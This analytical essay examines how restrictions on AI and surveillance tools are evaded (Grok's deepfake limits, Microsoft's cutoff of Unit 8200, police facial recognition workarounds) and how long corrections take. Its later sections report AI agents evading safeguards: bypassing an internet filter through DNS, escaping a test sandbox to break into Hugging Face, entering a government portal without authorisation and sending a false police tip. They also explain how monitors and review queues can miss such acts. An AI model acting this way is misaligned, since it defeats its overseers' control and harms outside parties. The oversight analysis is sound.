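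X's first limit, on 9 January, restricted image generation to paying users. It changed who could generate images, although the problem was what people were asking for. Deepfake expert Henry Ajder told Fortune (2026) that the limit was "a blunt instrument" and that a month's subscription would not stop anyone.

On 14 January X announced further restrictions. DW quotes the company as saying it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. X also said it would geoblock the generation of such images, both through the account and in the chatbot inside X, by refusing requests from places where they are illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* summarised this as a worldwide block on such edits, and many readers must have understood it that way. X's wording was narrower, and journalists soon found gaps in the restrictions.

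Diciu reported for the British broadcaster LBC that, in tests, Guardian journalists used the standalone app to make sexualised clips from photographs of fully clothed women, then posted them on X. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a test that a Verge reporter ran on pictures of himself.

| Way into Grok | What the 14 January announcement covered | What journalists then found |
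|---|---|---|
| Public account on X | Edits blocked everywhere; geoblock on new images | Far fewer sexualised images |
| Chatbot inside X | Geoblock only | Still undressed a man, free of charge |
| Standalone app | Not mentioned | Still made sexualised clips of women; still undressed a man |
| Website | Not mentioned | Still undressed a man, with no account needed |

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, describes the largest test. Nine reporters gave Grok photographs and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not agreed or would be humiliated. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round five days later, according to Malwarebytes. The drop from 82% to 67% could be chance in samples of this size. The reporters also chose the requests, so the rates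 do not measure how much of the total use X had stopped. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that the public account was no longer producing such images in the same volume, which suggests that the restriction worked where X had applied it.

OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems refused the same requests, so it was possible to recognise such requests. This makes xAI's position very different from Anthropic's in June. Like xAI, these companies did not know whether the people in the photographs had consented. They refused anyway, and accepted that they would sometimes turn away people who wanted such pictures of themselves.

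Britain's Online Safety Act also treated X and the standalone Grok service differently. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three weeks later, Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explained that the regulator could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service. The act covers content that users share with each other, but generally not an image that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. An image made in the app could therefore fall outside the act until the user posted it on X. The British data protection authority, which enforces a different law, was able to open an investigation into both companies.

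On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, and it has not made a finding yet. The European Commission had opened its own investigation into the risks of building Grok into X on 26 January. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, although EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service. On 3 December, the week a separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect, she was still waiting for the outcome of the Commission's case.

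Offlimits, a nonprofit that works against online sexual abuse, sued xAI and two X companies in a Dutch court in February. The companies' lawyers said that xAI had strengthened its filters on 20 January and flatly denied that Grok could still make sexualised images of real people. PPC Land (2026) notes that the measures they described applied to the chatbot inside X and to the website, and that the court record is less clear about the app. On 9 March, the day the court says the companies sent that denial, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video from a photograph of a real person. On 26 March the court ruled against the companies because they had failed to show that their safeguards worked (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*).

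The court banned xAI from making or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and barred X from offering Grok while Grok does so. X's geoblock could not meet this order because it depends on where the user is. The Media Leader had pointed out in January that a user in a country that allows such images could still make one of someone living in a country that forbids them. Offlimits (2026) concludes that xAI must withdraw the function everywhere, since Grok does not check where the people in the pictures live. The court's own summary limits the ban to images of Dutch residents and to images made or distributed in the Netherlands, and does not use the word "worldwide". But unless xAI finds a way to recognise Dutch residents, Offlimits is right about the practical effect, and xAI is in the same position as Anthropic was on 12 June.

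### Missing some of the target or blocking lawful use

A provider that cannot pick out the targeted use has to either leave some of it running or block lawful use as well. Coverage measures only the first problem, and the share of lawful use that the correction stops by mistake measures the second. The June shutdown reached full coverage on the servers where it applied, but it also stopped every lawful use of both models.

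A filter lets the provider choose a point in between. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls the extra strictness a "safety margin". It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are for a forbidden use. A loose filter catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, or about 5,000 lawful requests. A strict filter catches 99 and wrongly blocks 5%, or about 50,000. Moving from the loose filter to the strict one therefore blocks about 5,000 more lawful requests for each additional forbidden request it catches. The strict filter is worth having only if one forbidden request does more harm than 5,000 needless refusals. That could easily be true of a request for help attacking a power grid, but it is unlikely to be true of a request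 to copy a song lyric.

Users lose less from strict blocking if blocked requests go to a weaker model instead of being refused. If the weaker model's answer is worth four-fifths as much to the user as the stronger model's, users lose as much value from 5,000 redirected requests as from 1,000 refused outright.

The result depends even more on how common the forbidden use is. Suppose the same two filters screen a million image requests, of which 65% are forbidden, the share of sexualised images in the Grok sample. The strict filter then stops 58,500 more forbidden requests than the other and 15,750 more lawful ones, about one lawful request for every four forbidden. The true share of forbidden requests was lower, because some of the sexualised images will have shown consenting or fictional people. Even at 20%, the strict filter would block only two more lawful requests for each extra forbidden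 one.

So X could have stopped most of the harm with little disruption to lawful users, but it let much of the harm continue. Anthropic could stop the forbidden use only by causing lawful users enormous disruption, and it did so within hours. The most likely explanation is that mistakes had very different consequences for the two companies. Anthropic would have broken a federal order if it had let one foreign national through. When Grok undressed someone in a picture without consent, that person suffered the harm, while a stricter filter would have driven away some of X and xAI's users.

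The Dutch court put part of that burden back on the three companies by setting a penalty of €100,000 for each day that a company disobeys. The penalty is capped at €10 million per company, so after 100 days of violations a company would owe nothing more under that order, even if it still had not fixed Grok.

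## Routes by which a restricted use continues

X and xAI could have fixed the gaps in Grok's limits because together they controlled every way to access it. But many routes around a restriction are outside the control of the party that imposed it. The Pentagon's phase-out allowed most of its continued use of Claude, whereas in the cases below, use continued despite a restriction.

### Another supplier

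On 25 September 2025 Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, from part of its Azure cloud. In August the Guardian and the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine had reported that the unit was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in Europe. By July the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft opened a review, found evidence for parts of the reporting, and disabled specific storage and AI services (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*).

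The Israeli military unit had probably moved the calls before Microsoft cut off its access. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes the Guardian's report that the unit appeared to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to AWS, Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had backed up its data beforehand and that the cutoff did no operational damage. The officials had reason to play down the loss, but the backup is easy to believe because news of Microsoft's review had come out on 16 August, 40 days before the cutoff.

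A spokesperson quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) said that the restriction affected a small subset of services to a single unit and that most of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military remained intact.

Microsoft could withdraw its own services, but its customer could copy the data to any other company with enough storage. Amazon could have closed this route by refusing the data. Microsoft might have blocked large transfers on the day it opened its review, but that would have meant freezing a military's data based on a newspaper report. Berger warns that if such cutoffs become common, security agencies may stop relying on private suppliers, which would leave the suppliers with no influence. A court or regulator with power over the Dutch data centre would have been better placed to order the data to stay there.

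Microsoft has since finished its inquiry and announced stricter checks before it makes deals with security agencies. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), the investigators used only Microsoft's business records and never looked at the contents of the military's data, so they could not establish what the unit had stored. Skai.gr's *Πώς παρακολουθεί το Ισραήλ τους Παλαιστίνιους με τη βοήθεια υπηρεσίας της Amazon* (2026) summarises a new Guardian investigation, published in November 2026, which alleges that Israeli intelligence services upload photographs, videos and other confidential material to Amazon's cloud. This fits the plan that sources described in 2025, but it does not prove that the phone calls went there too.

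Whether the cutoff worked depends on whether it was meant to end Microsoft's help with the surveillance or the surveillance itself. Microsoft told Israeli officials that it was not in the business of helping with mass surveillance of civilians, and it stopped providing those services. Nothing published so far suggests that the surveillance stopped.

### A neighbouring police force or a private camera network

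Facial recognition software compares a photograph of a face with those in a large database. By 2024, 21 US cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to prohibit police from using it, according to a trade association's count in a Washington Post report by MacMillan (2024). A city council's ban does not bind the police in the next town.

Some facial recognition bans allowed certain uses from the start. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) reported that police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, could still use a match as evidence if it came from another police force, but not from a business. The police chief in nearby Northampton believed both were allowed there, but Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said Northampton's law contained no such exceptions.

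A tighter 2020 resolution in Austin, Texas, also forbids city staff to use "information obtained" from facial recognition, unless there is imminent danger and the city manager approves. Austin officers nevertheless received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a suburb that subscribes to Clearview AI. Clearview's database holds billions of images taken from the web. Austin officers had requested at least six of the searches by email. Leander officers may have sent the other results without a request. Austin's police department said it had never authorised any of this.

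The problem in Austin was the ease of evading the restriction, not its wording. Officers could ask a colleague in another force to run a search, and hardly anyone outside the two forces was likely to find out. Police treat a match as a lead rather than as evidence, so in most places prosecutors do not have to tell defendants about it. MacMillan learned of the Austin searches through public records requests and confidential sources. The searches in San Francisco came to light more easily because the city requires its police to report every year on their use of surveillance technology. Officers there had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the 2019 ban, and none produced a match. The department admitted that the requests broke the city's law, but the city did not penalise it.

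Leander's police chief could have closed this route by forbidding such favours, and Clearview could also have done more. Its terms already barred customers from sharing access outside their own agency, and in 2023 the company told customers it would limit the export of results, but a Leander officer apparently kept pasting images into emails.

In New Orleans, the outside body was Project NOLA, a private network of 5,000 cameras run by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde. The newer cameras can recognise faces as people walk past. According to StateScoop, a 2022 city ordinance limited police to searching for specific suspects in violent crimes, with a separate request for each search. Project NOLA's system instead scans every passing face and alerts officers when it finds someone on a watch list. Some of those people are wanted by the authorities, and Lagarde tracks others on his own initiative,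 according to Michigan Public (2025).

The Washington Post revealed in May 2025 that police had used the network in secret for two years and that it had played a part in dozens of arrests. The police said they had already paused the arrangement. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails showing that officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects in November, seven months into the pause. In one email, Lagarde told a detective that he had reactivated her account. Project NOLA had no contract with the police that the department could cancel. Officers dealt with it individually by phone, text and email, and Lagarde controlled the accounts. Matthew Wollenweber, the researcher who obtained the emails, says that the department never ordered officers to stop.

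In the Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Face Value*, Rafael Goyeneche defends the arrangement, arguing that the ordinance lets police use a match if they neither requested it nor controlled the system. That argument might excuse an unrequested alert, but not a search that a detective requests by sending in a photograph. The department dismissed Wollenweber's complaint on different grounds, saying that sending such a request was not a "use" of facial recognition.

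A written order from the police chief would have removed most of the ambiguity. The department could also have withdrawn its permission for Project NOLA to put cameras on city property. Instead, Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported, two council members proposed to expand what police could do, and one of them withdrew the proposal in August 2025. In September 2026, The Lens' opinion piece *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology* (2026) complained that nobody had been held accountable for the violations. Wollenweber has received no records from after November 2025. Stanley, of the ACLU, presumes that the searches continue, which is reasonable but unproven.

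### Resellers and personal accounts

When a provider bans a user, it usually bans an account, and people can buy access through someone else's. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post about a rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks to freely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Security companies are tracking the same rise, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

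An illegal reseller sells access to a model without the provider's permission. The provider sees only the reseller's account, so it cannot tell when a request comes from somebody it has already banned. It can find and close accounts that behave like many customers at once, but a reseller can open or buy another. Police and payment companies could make the business harder to run.

The NCSC's explanation mentions both resellers and open models but does not estimate how many attacks depend on each. If most attackers could easily switch to an open model, closing every reseller would barely reduce the attacks. The agency's main advice is ordinary good security, which works against either route and which it says would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

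Office workers use the same kind of route, mostly with no bad intent. An employer blocks a chatbot on its own computers, and staff open it on their phones. Three surveys give very different figures for this:

- Zapier, a software company, surveyed 1,005 US workers at companies with at least 500 employees. Boston 25 News' *79% of workers have entered sensitive info like logins into AI* reports that 26% had used a personal device or account to reach an AI tool their employer restricted.
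- A survey by PagerDuty, another software company, put the share of office workers who secretly use banned AI tools at about two-thirds, as reported by Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*.
- Deloitte found that 31% of UK workers use generative AI without their employer's knowledge, according to ITPro's *Workers are so keen on using AI at work that they're paying*. Workers had spent £958 million of their own money on such tools.

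The surveys asked different questions. Deloitte's figure includes use that broke no rule, because an employer may not know about a tool it has never banned. Zapier's 26% is a share of all the workers surveyed, including those whose employers block nothing, so the share among workers who face a block must be higher. If half of the workers surveyed faced a block, it would be 52%. The surveys also count someone who broke the rule once the same as someone who breaks it every day, so none of the three figures measures how much use a block stops.

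Employers could prevent much of this use of personal accounts by approving tools faster and offering a better choice of them, without stricter blocking, which cannot reach a private phone. Among people who used personal AI accounts for work, 39% told Zapier that getting a tool from their employer was too slow or difficult, and 33% said their employer's tools did not fit their needs. These changes would do less for the 53% who preferred their own tools.

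### Copies that nobody can recall

As the first section explained, published model weights cannot be recalled, and the copies soon diverge from the original. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that users increasingly publish altered versions of existing ones. Free software runs compressed versions on home computers. A regulator's order for the site to take down one model would also have to identify the versions derived from it. Only the developer could have closed this route completely, by not publishing the weights. After publication, websites can stop offering the model and cloud companies can refuse to run it, which makes it harder to find and to use on a large scale.

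Open models also limit what a restriction on a closed model can achieve. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model released in late January 2026. It was competitive with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks, though it was worse at finding and exploiting software flaws. The two closed models were one to two months older, so a ban on them would have delayed a determined user by a couple of months at most on the structured tasks, and by longer on finding flaws.

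Datasets are hard to withdraw. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. Microsoft and Duke University withdrew two of these, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, in 2019 after criticism that the people pictured had not consented. Researchers continued to use both because other websites hosted copies and other datasets contained the same pictures. Journals and conferences could have refused papers that relied on the withdrawn data, which would have removed much of the reason to use it.

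LAION-5B, a dataset for training image generators, was easier to correct than a dataset of image files because it contained more than five billion captioned web links, not the pictures themselves. Once a website deleted a picture, anyone who had not yet downloaded it could no longer get it through the link. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that more than 1,000 of the linked images were verified child sexual abuse material. LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, took it offline and in August 2024 published a version without the links it had identified as suspect. Neither step affected pictures that people had already downloaded or image generators already trained on the data, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

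### Does moved use make restrictions pointless?

Gomes argues that restricting access to models without offering a supervised alternative may move risks elsewhere rather than reduce them. Use would shift from auditable services to private copies and foreign providers that nobody monitors. As evidence, Gomes cites the growth of open models, staff use of prohibited AI tools, and a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in under eight months.

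This evidence shows that some restricted use moves elsewhere, but not what share, because Gomes does not compare the use that moved with the use that the restrictions stopped. For example, the $160 million of smuggled chips could be most of what buyers would otherwise have obtained legally, or very little of it.

With full displacement, every blocked use returns by another route. With partial displacement, some of it stops for good. The first section's formula counted uses, but Gomes's worry is that a moved use may also do more harm than the original one. Let *c* be coverage, *b* the share of blocked uses that return, and *m* the harm of a moved use compared with an original one. Then:

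Harm after the restriction ÷ harm before it = 1 − *c* + *c* × *b* × *m*

The restriction reduces harm whenever *b* × *m* is below 1, where *b* is the share of blocked uses that return and *m* is the harm of a moved use relative to the original. With the first section's figures (90% coverage and a 20% return rate), 28% of the harm remains if moved uses are no worse than before, and 64% remains if each is three times as harmful. If half the blocked uses return and are three times as harmful, total harm rises to 145% of its earlier level. Partial displacement can therefore increase total harm, but only when moved uses are much more harmful than before.

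A restricted use that continues by another route can also be less dangerous. San Francisco's officers got no matches from their outside searches, and an attacker who falls back on a weaker model may find fewer flaws. But restrictions tend to deter casual users first, and the more determined users who remain may go unmonitored at their new supplier.

Data on police facial recognition searches come closest to measuring how a restricted use continues. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* reports a watchdog's figures on New York, where police may use facial recognition within limits. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026) covers Detroit, where police tightened their rules after several wrongful arrests and a legal settlement.

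| Place | Published count | What a displacement rate would also need |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | At least 5 outside requests after the 2019 ban | Searches before the ban |
| Austin | At least 13 outside results after the 2020 ban | Searches before the ban, and any that reporters missed |
| New York | 98 approved outside requests in two years; about 26,000 searches by the main unit in 2025 | Requests that nobody logged, and searches that the limits prevented |
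| Detroit | 100 of its own searches in 2023, 28 in 2024, 9 in 2025 | Searches by other forces on Detroit's behalf |

None of these counts is a displacement rate, which requires the amount of use before the restriction, the amount blocked and the amount that reappeared elsewhere. No such rate has emerged for Unit 8200's data, resold model access or withdrawn datasets either. The counts still make full displacement look unlikely for police searches. New York approved about 49 outside requests a year, or one for every 530 searches by the main unit. But all 98 logged requests went to US Customs and Border Protection, so the log omits at least one search, which a fire department official ran through Clearview at an investigator's request. Detroit's searches fell by 91%, and neighbouring forces would have had to run about 90 extra searches a year to offset that. That is possible, but the department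 had also just settled a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest, which gave officers a good reason to search less.

Criminologists have measured displacement much more thoroughly than AI researchers have. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and street lighting. Crime moved in 26% of the observations, and in 27% the benefit spread to places or targets the measure did not cover. Where crime moved, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the original reduction. Displacement is probably greater in AI, because switching to another model is often easier than finding another place to burgle, but these findings are still a good reason not to assume that all of a restricted use will move elsewhere.

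The extra cost of using another route stops some users. Suppose a restriction blocks 900 uses a day, worth between £0 and £10 each to users, spread evenly. If a bypass costs £4 per use, the 360 uses worth less than that stop and 540 continue. At £8, only 180 continue. This calculation applies only if users pay the cost for every use. Unit 8200 had to move its data once, and after that each search of the phone calls need not cost more than before. A one-off cost does little to stop a state agency with a large budget and a lasting need, though it deters occasional users.

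Delaying a restricted use helps even if all of it eventually resumes. If people use a system 1,000 times a day and need 60 days to set up a replacement, the restriction prevents 60,000 uses and none after that. This only briefly interrupts surveillance, but the delay can matter far more for a model that finds software flaws, because companies can use those 60 days to repair flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited, and the repairs remain after the attackers have a replacement.

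## How long each stage of a correction takes

Delay also works against the people who make a correction. They may need weeks to notice a problem and minutes to fix it, or the reverse. Correction latency has five stages:

1. from the problem to its detection
2. from detection to review by a person
3. from review to a decision
4. from the decision to a technical change
5. from that change to its effect on every running copy

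In the first section's example of a system with 1,000 uses a day, the problem began on the day of the order, so the first three stages took no time. In several of the cases below, those stages took most of the total time.

These stages extend a measure from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn that AI companies are handing more and more of their own research to AI agents. Other AI systems, called monitors, read what the agents do and flag anything suspicious. *Handoff* proposes that companies disclose their "time-to-review-and-patch", the sum of three lags: from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy.

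Three lags may be enough for a training run on a company's own servers, where the reviewer can often stop the job too, but they are too few when one organisation makes the decision and another controls the switch. The Pentagon announced its decision about Claude in a single post and took about seven months to carry it out. A single figure for "review to remedy" would hide the difference between those two steps. Dividing the third lag into deciding, acting and spreading the change also shows which fix is needed: clearer rules if deciding is slow, a better switch if acting is slow, and a way to reach every copy if spreading the change is slow.

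A reviewer who cleared every flag within a minute would score extremely well on any measure of speed. Pistillo and colleagues therefore pair their speed measure with a second one, the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the people. Apollo has run tests of this kind on monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no company has published one for its human reviewers.

### Two and a half hours at OpenAI

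On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, not the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent's search tool returned nothing useful and a filter blocked its direct request to a public chatbot. The agent then found that the domain name system (DNS), which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, still reached the outside world, and it used DNS to send the chatbot questions. It asked for the capital of France, received the answer "Paris", and sent 18 more questions.

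DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* gives the times from OpenAI's report. The chatbot's reply arrived at 9:50, the monitor raised a highest-priority alert at 10:02, a reviewer acknowledged it at 10:05, and the run continued until 12:34.

| Stage | Clock times | Minutes | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem to detection | 9:50 to 10:02 | 12 | 7% |
| Detection to review | 10:02 to 10:05 | 3 | 2% |
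| Review to stop (decision, change and effect) | 10:05 to 12:34 | 149 | 91% |

The monitor and the reviewer were both quick. According to OpenAI, the rest of the delay occurred because the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff eventually stopped it by hand.

OpenAI has not said how much of the 149 minutes was spent deciding and how much was spent acting. Most of it probably went to the third stage, the decision, because the confusion was about whether to stop the run at all. But a fault in the fourth stage caused that confusion. Staff who expected a serious alert to stop the run automatically could easily have assumed that a run still going had been allowed to continue.

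A month earlier, on 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set two 30-minute limits for this situation. The monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. The alert came at 10:02, so the pause was due by 10:32, but the run continued for two hours and two minutes past that deadline.

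The agent did little damage in that time and failed to identify the blogger. OpenAI abandoned the training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It also published the timeline, so outsiders can tell how long each stage took, which is possible for few of the other cases in this section.

### What a 35-second switch can do

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job receives its own identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that number still has permission. A monitor or a member of staff can stop the job by withdrawing the permission. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails, so work stops rather than continuing unchecked.

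NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's figure of at most 35 seconds between the instruction to stop a job and the point where the job can make no more progress. The delay comes from a cache, which temporarily stores recent permissions so that the software doesn't have to check permission for every request. This is a small example of the fifth stage, because Control Room has recorded the job as stopped, but machines holding an older permission can continue for a few seconds. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

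The switch no longer depends on the research job's own code to obey. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, that code may keep running, but it gets nothing further from the model. Control Room covers only OpenAI's research, and the company has separate systems for taking down its public models. OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how the system performs under different conditions.

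How much Control Room would have helped in September depends on whether the alert triggered the stop automatically or staff had to decide. With an automatic stop, the run would have ended 12 minutes and 35 seconds after the agent got its answer, a reduction of 92%. If staff had still needed to decide, and had hesitated for as long as they did, the switch's 35 seconds would have started only after that delay. If they had taken the full half hour that the August rule allowed before pressing the button, the total would have been just under 43 minutes, and making the switch instantaneous would have saved about 1% of it.

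OpenAI's targets would allow a longer wait. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company checks its frontier training runs at the end of each of the agent's turns and is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Even if OpenAI met every target, an agent could misbehave for 30 minutes before the next check, another 30 before the alert, and another 30 while staff investigated, for a total of 90 minutes plus the 35 seconds.

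Monitors that block an action before it happens avoid this wait, but Pistillo and colleagues note that such monitors generally block one action at a time and leave the agent free to look for another way to do the same thing. The September agent looked for another way after the filter rejected its first request.

### Problems that nobody notices for weeks

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. Detection took 54 days, and notifying the government took another 30. Australian officials said that the agent had not accessed personal data.

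OpenAI's first stage ended on day 54, but the Australian government's lasted until day 84 because the portal's owner had no reason to look for the weakness before then. When one organisation finds a problem that another has to correct, late notification delays the correction just as late discovery would.

In a similar case in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable". A switch that works in 35 seconds would have made no difference in either case. Even a switch that took a day would have added less than 2% to the Australian delay.

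Detection is often slow because nobody is monitoring. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for that test. When it later ran its current monitors on a replay of the agents' recorded behaviour, it found that they would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face.

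OpenAI ran this replay itself, on an incident it had already studied closely, so the monitors may do worse on an unfamiliar one. But the 30 hours matter more than the 30 minutes, because OpenAI's problem in July was the lack of an alert. With 30 hours of warning, even the fumbled stop of September would have been fast enough.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this takes about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. The monitoring needs this computing power whether or not anything goes wrong, so OpenAI will face constant pressure to monitor less.

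Wider monitoring still misses things. After the September incident OpenAI found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS, and Mediafax reports that the monitors had not rated all of them seriously enough. In some cases, the agent's failure to get the information it was looking for was taken as a sign that it had not got out. The monitors also rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that this is not always an accurate record of a model's motives. Detection in 12 minutes is a good result, but it comes from a case that the monitors caught, so it can't be assumed to be typical.

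### Queues for human review

The reviewer in September had one urgent alert and reached it in three minutes. Pistillo and colleagues ask what would happen if an incident produced 5,000 flags while staff could review only about 50 a week. Clearing them would take about 100 weeks, or nearly two years. If staff reviewed the flags in order, the average flag would wait about 50 weeks, and the agents behind unreviewed flags could keep operating in the meantime.

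The figure of 50 comes from Anthropic, and the way Anthropic arrives at it weakens the example. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity every week. AI systems filter and summarise these, and people read about 50, or one in 2,000. At that rate, an extra 5,000 flags would add two or three reviews. The 100-week queue forms only if people have to review all 5,000, either because the filters rate every one as serious or because staff no longer trust the filters. Such a loss of trust is realistic in the kind of incident the report describes, since a monitor can have the same blind spots as the agents it watches.

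A company could also reply that it would speed up review in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge this in a note but doubt it would be enough. At ten times the usual capacity, the queue would still take ten weeks to clear, and clearing it in one week would require a hundred times the usual capacity.

The company can stop the harm without reading every flag. If all 5,000 come from one faulty model, a single decision to pause that model deals with them together. OpenAI took a similar approach after the Hugging Face break-in. It says it immediately paused its frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with a route to the internet, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. Pausing works well when the flags have a common cause, but it is much less attractive when they come from hundreds of unrelated jobs and only a few are serious.

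The effect of a queue also depends on whether the flagged activity continues while it waits. If an agent keeps running until someone reviews it, a week in the queue adds a week to the latency. Under OpenAI's rule, the agent pauses unless someone clears it in time, so a long queue holds up harmless work instead. Researchers whose jobs are paused will then press for quick clearances, and hurried reviewers may start clearing flags they have barely read.

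Waiting times also rise steeply before a team reaches its limit. For a single team with one queue, where flags arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length, a standard formula gives the average time from a flag to the end of its review:

Average time = 1 ÷ (reviews the team can do per week − flags that arrive per week)

If a team can review 50 flags a week and 40 arrive, a flag takes an average of about 17 hours to clear. If 49 arrive, the average is a full week. If 60 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 10 a week and reaches 520 after a year. Keeping reviewers busy nearly all the time leaves little room for an emergency, even though it seems efficient.

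### Comparing published times

Companies and journalists start counting from different events, so when one correction is reported as faster than another, the two times may cover different stages. The withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, which was the standard model in ChatGPT at the time, is one of the few corrections to a public model whose stages are known.

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to its model that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. In an account published that May, the company said it had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, which reduced the problem, and on Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version that took about 24 hours. Detecting the problem and deciding to act had taken about three days. Some testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly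 off, so OpenAI could have completed this first stage before any customer saw the update if it had paid more attention to their remarks.

The early shutdowns of Tay and Galactica were faster. Microsoft took Tay offline 16 hours after launch in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica's public demonstration after three days in 2022.

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert target | Monitoring picks up concerning activity | Staff receive an alert | 30 minutes |
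| OpenAI's pause rule | Staff receive a top-priority alert | Staff pause the activity unless they have cleared it | 30 minutes |
| OpenAI's Control Room | System receives an instruction to stop | Job can get no more model output | 35 seconds at most |
| OpenAI's September incident | Agent receives an outside reply | Staff stop the run | 2 hours 44 minutes |
| Australian health portal | Agent gains access | OpenAI discovers it | 54 days |
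| False police tip | Claude sends the tip | Anthropic has detected and reported it | About two months |
| GPT-4o rollback | Release of the update begins | Earlier version is back | About five days |
| Shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Government order arrives | Anthropic disables both models | Same evening |
| Claude at the Pentagon | President orders a phase-out | Official says use has ceased | 220 days |
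| Tay | Launch | Microsoft takes it offline | 16 hours |
| Galactica | Launch | Meta withdraws the demonstration | Three days |

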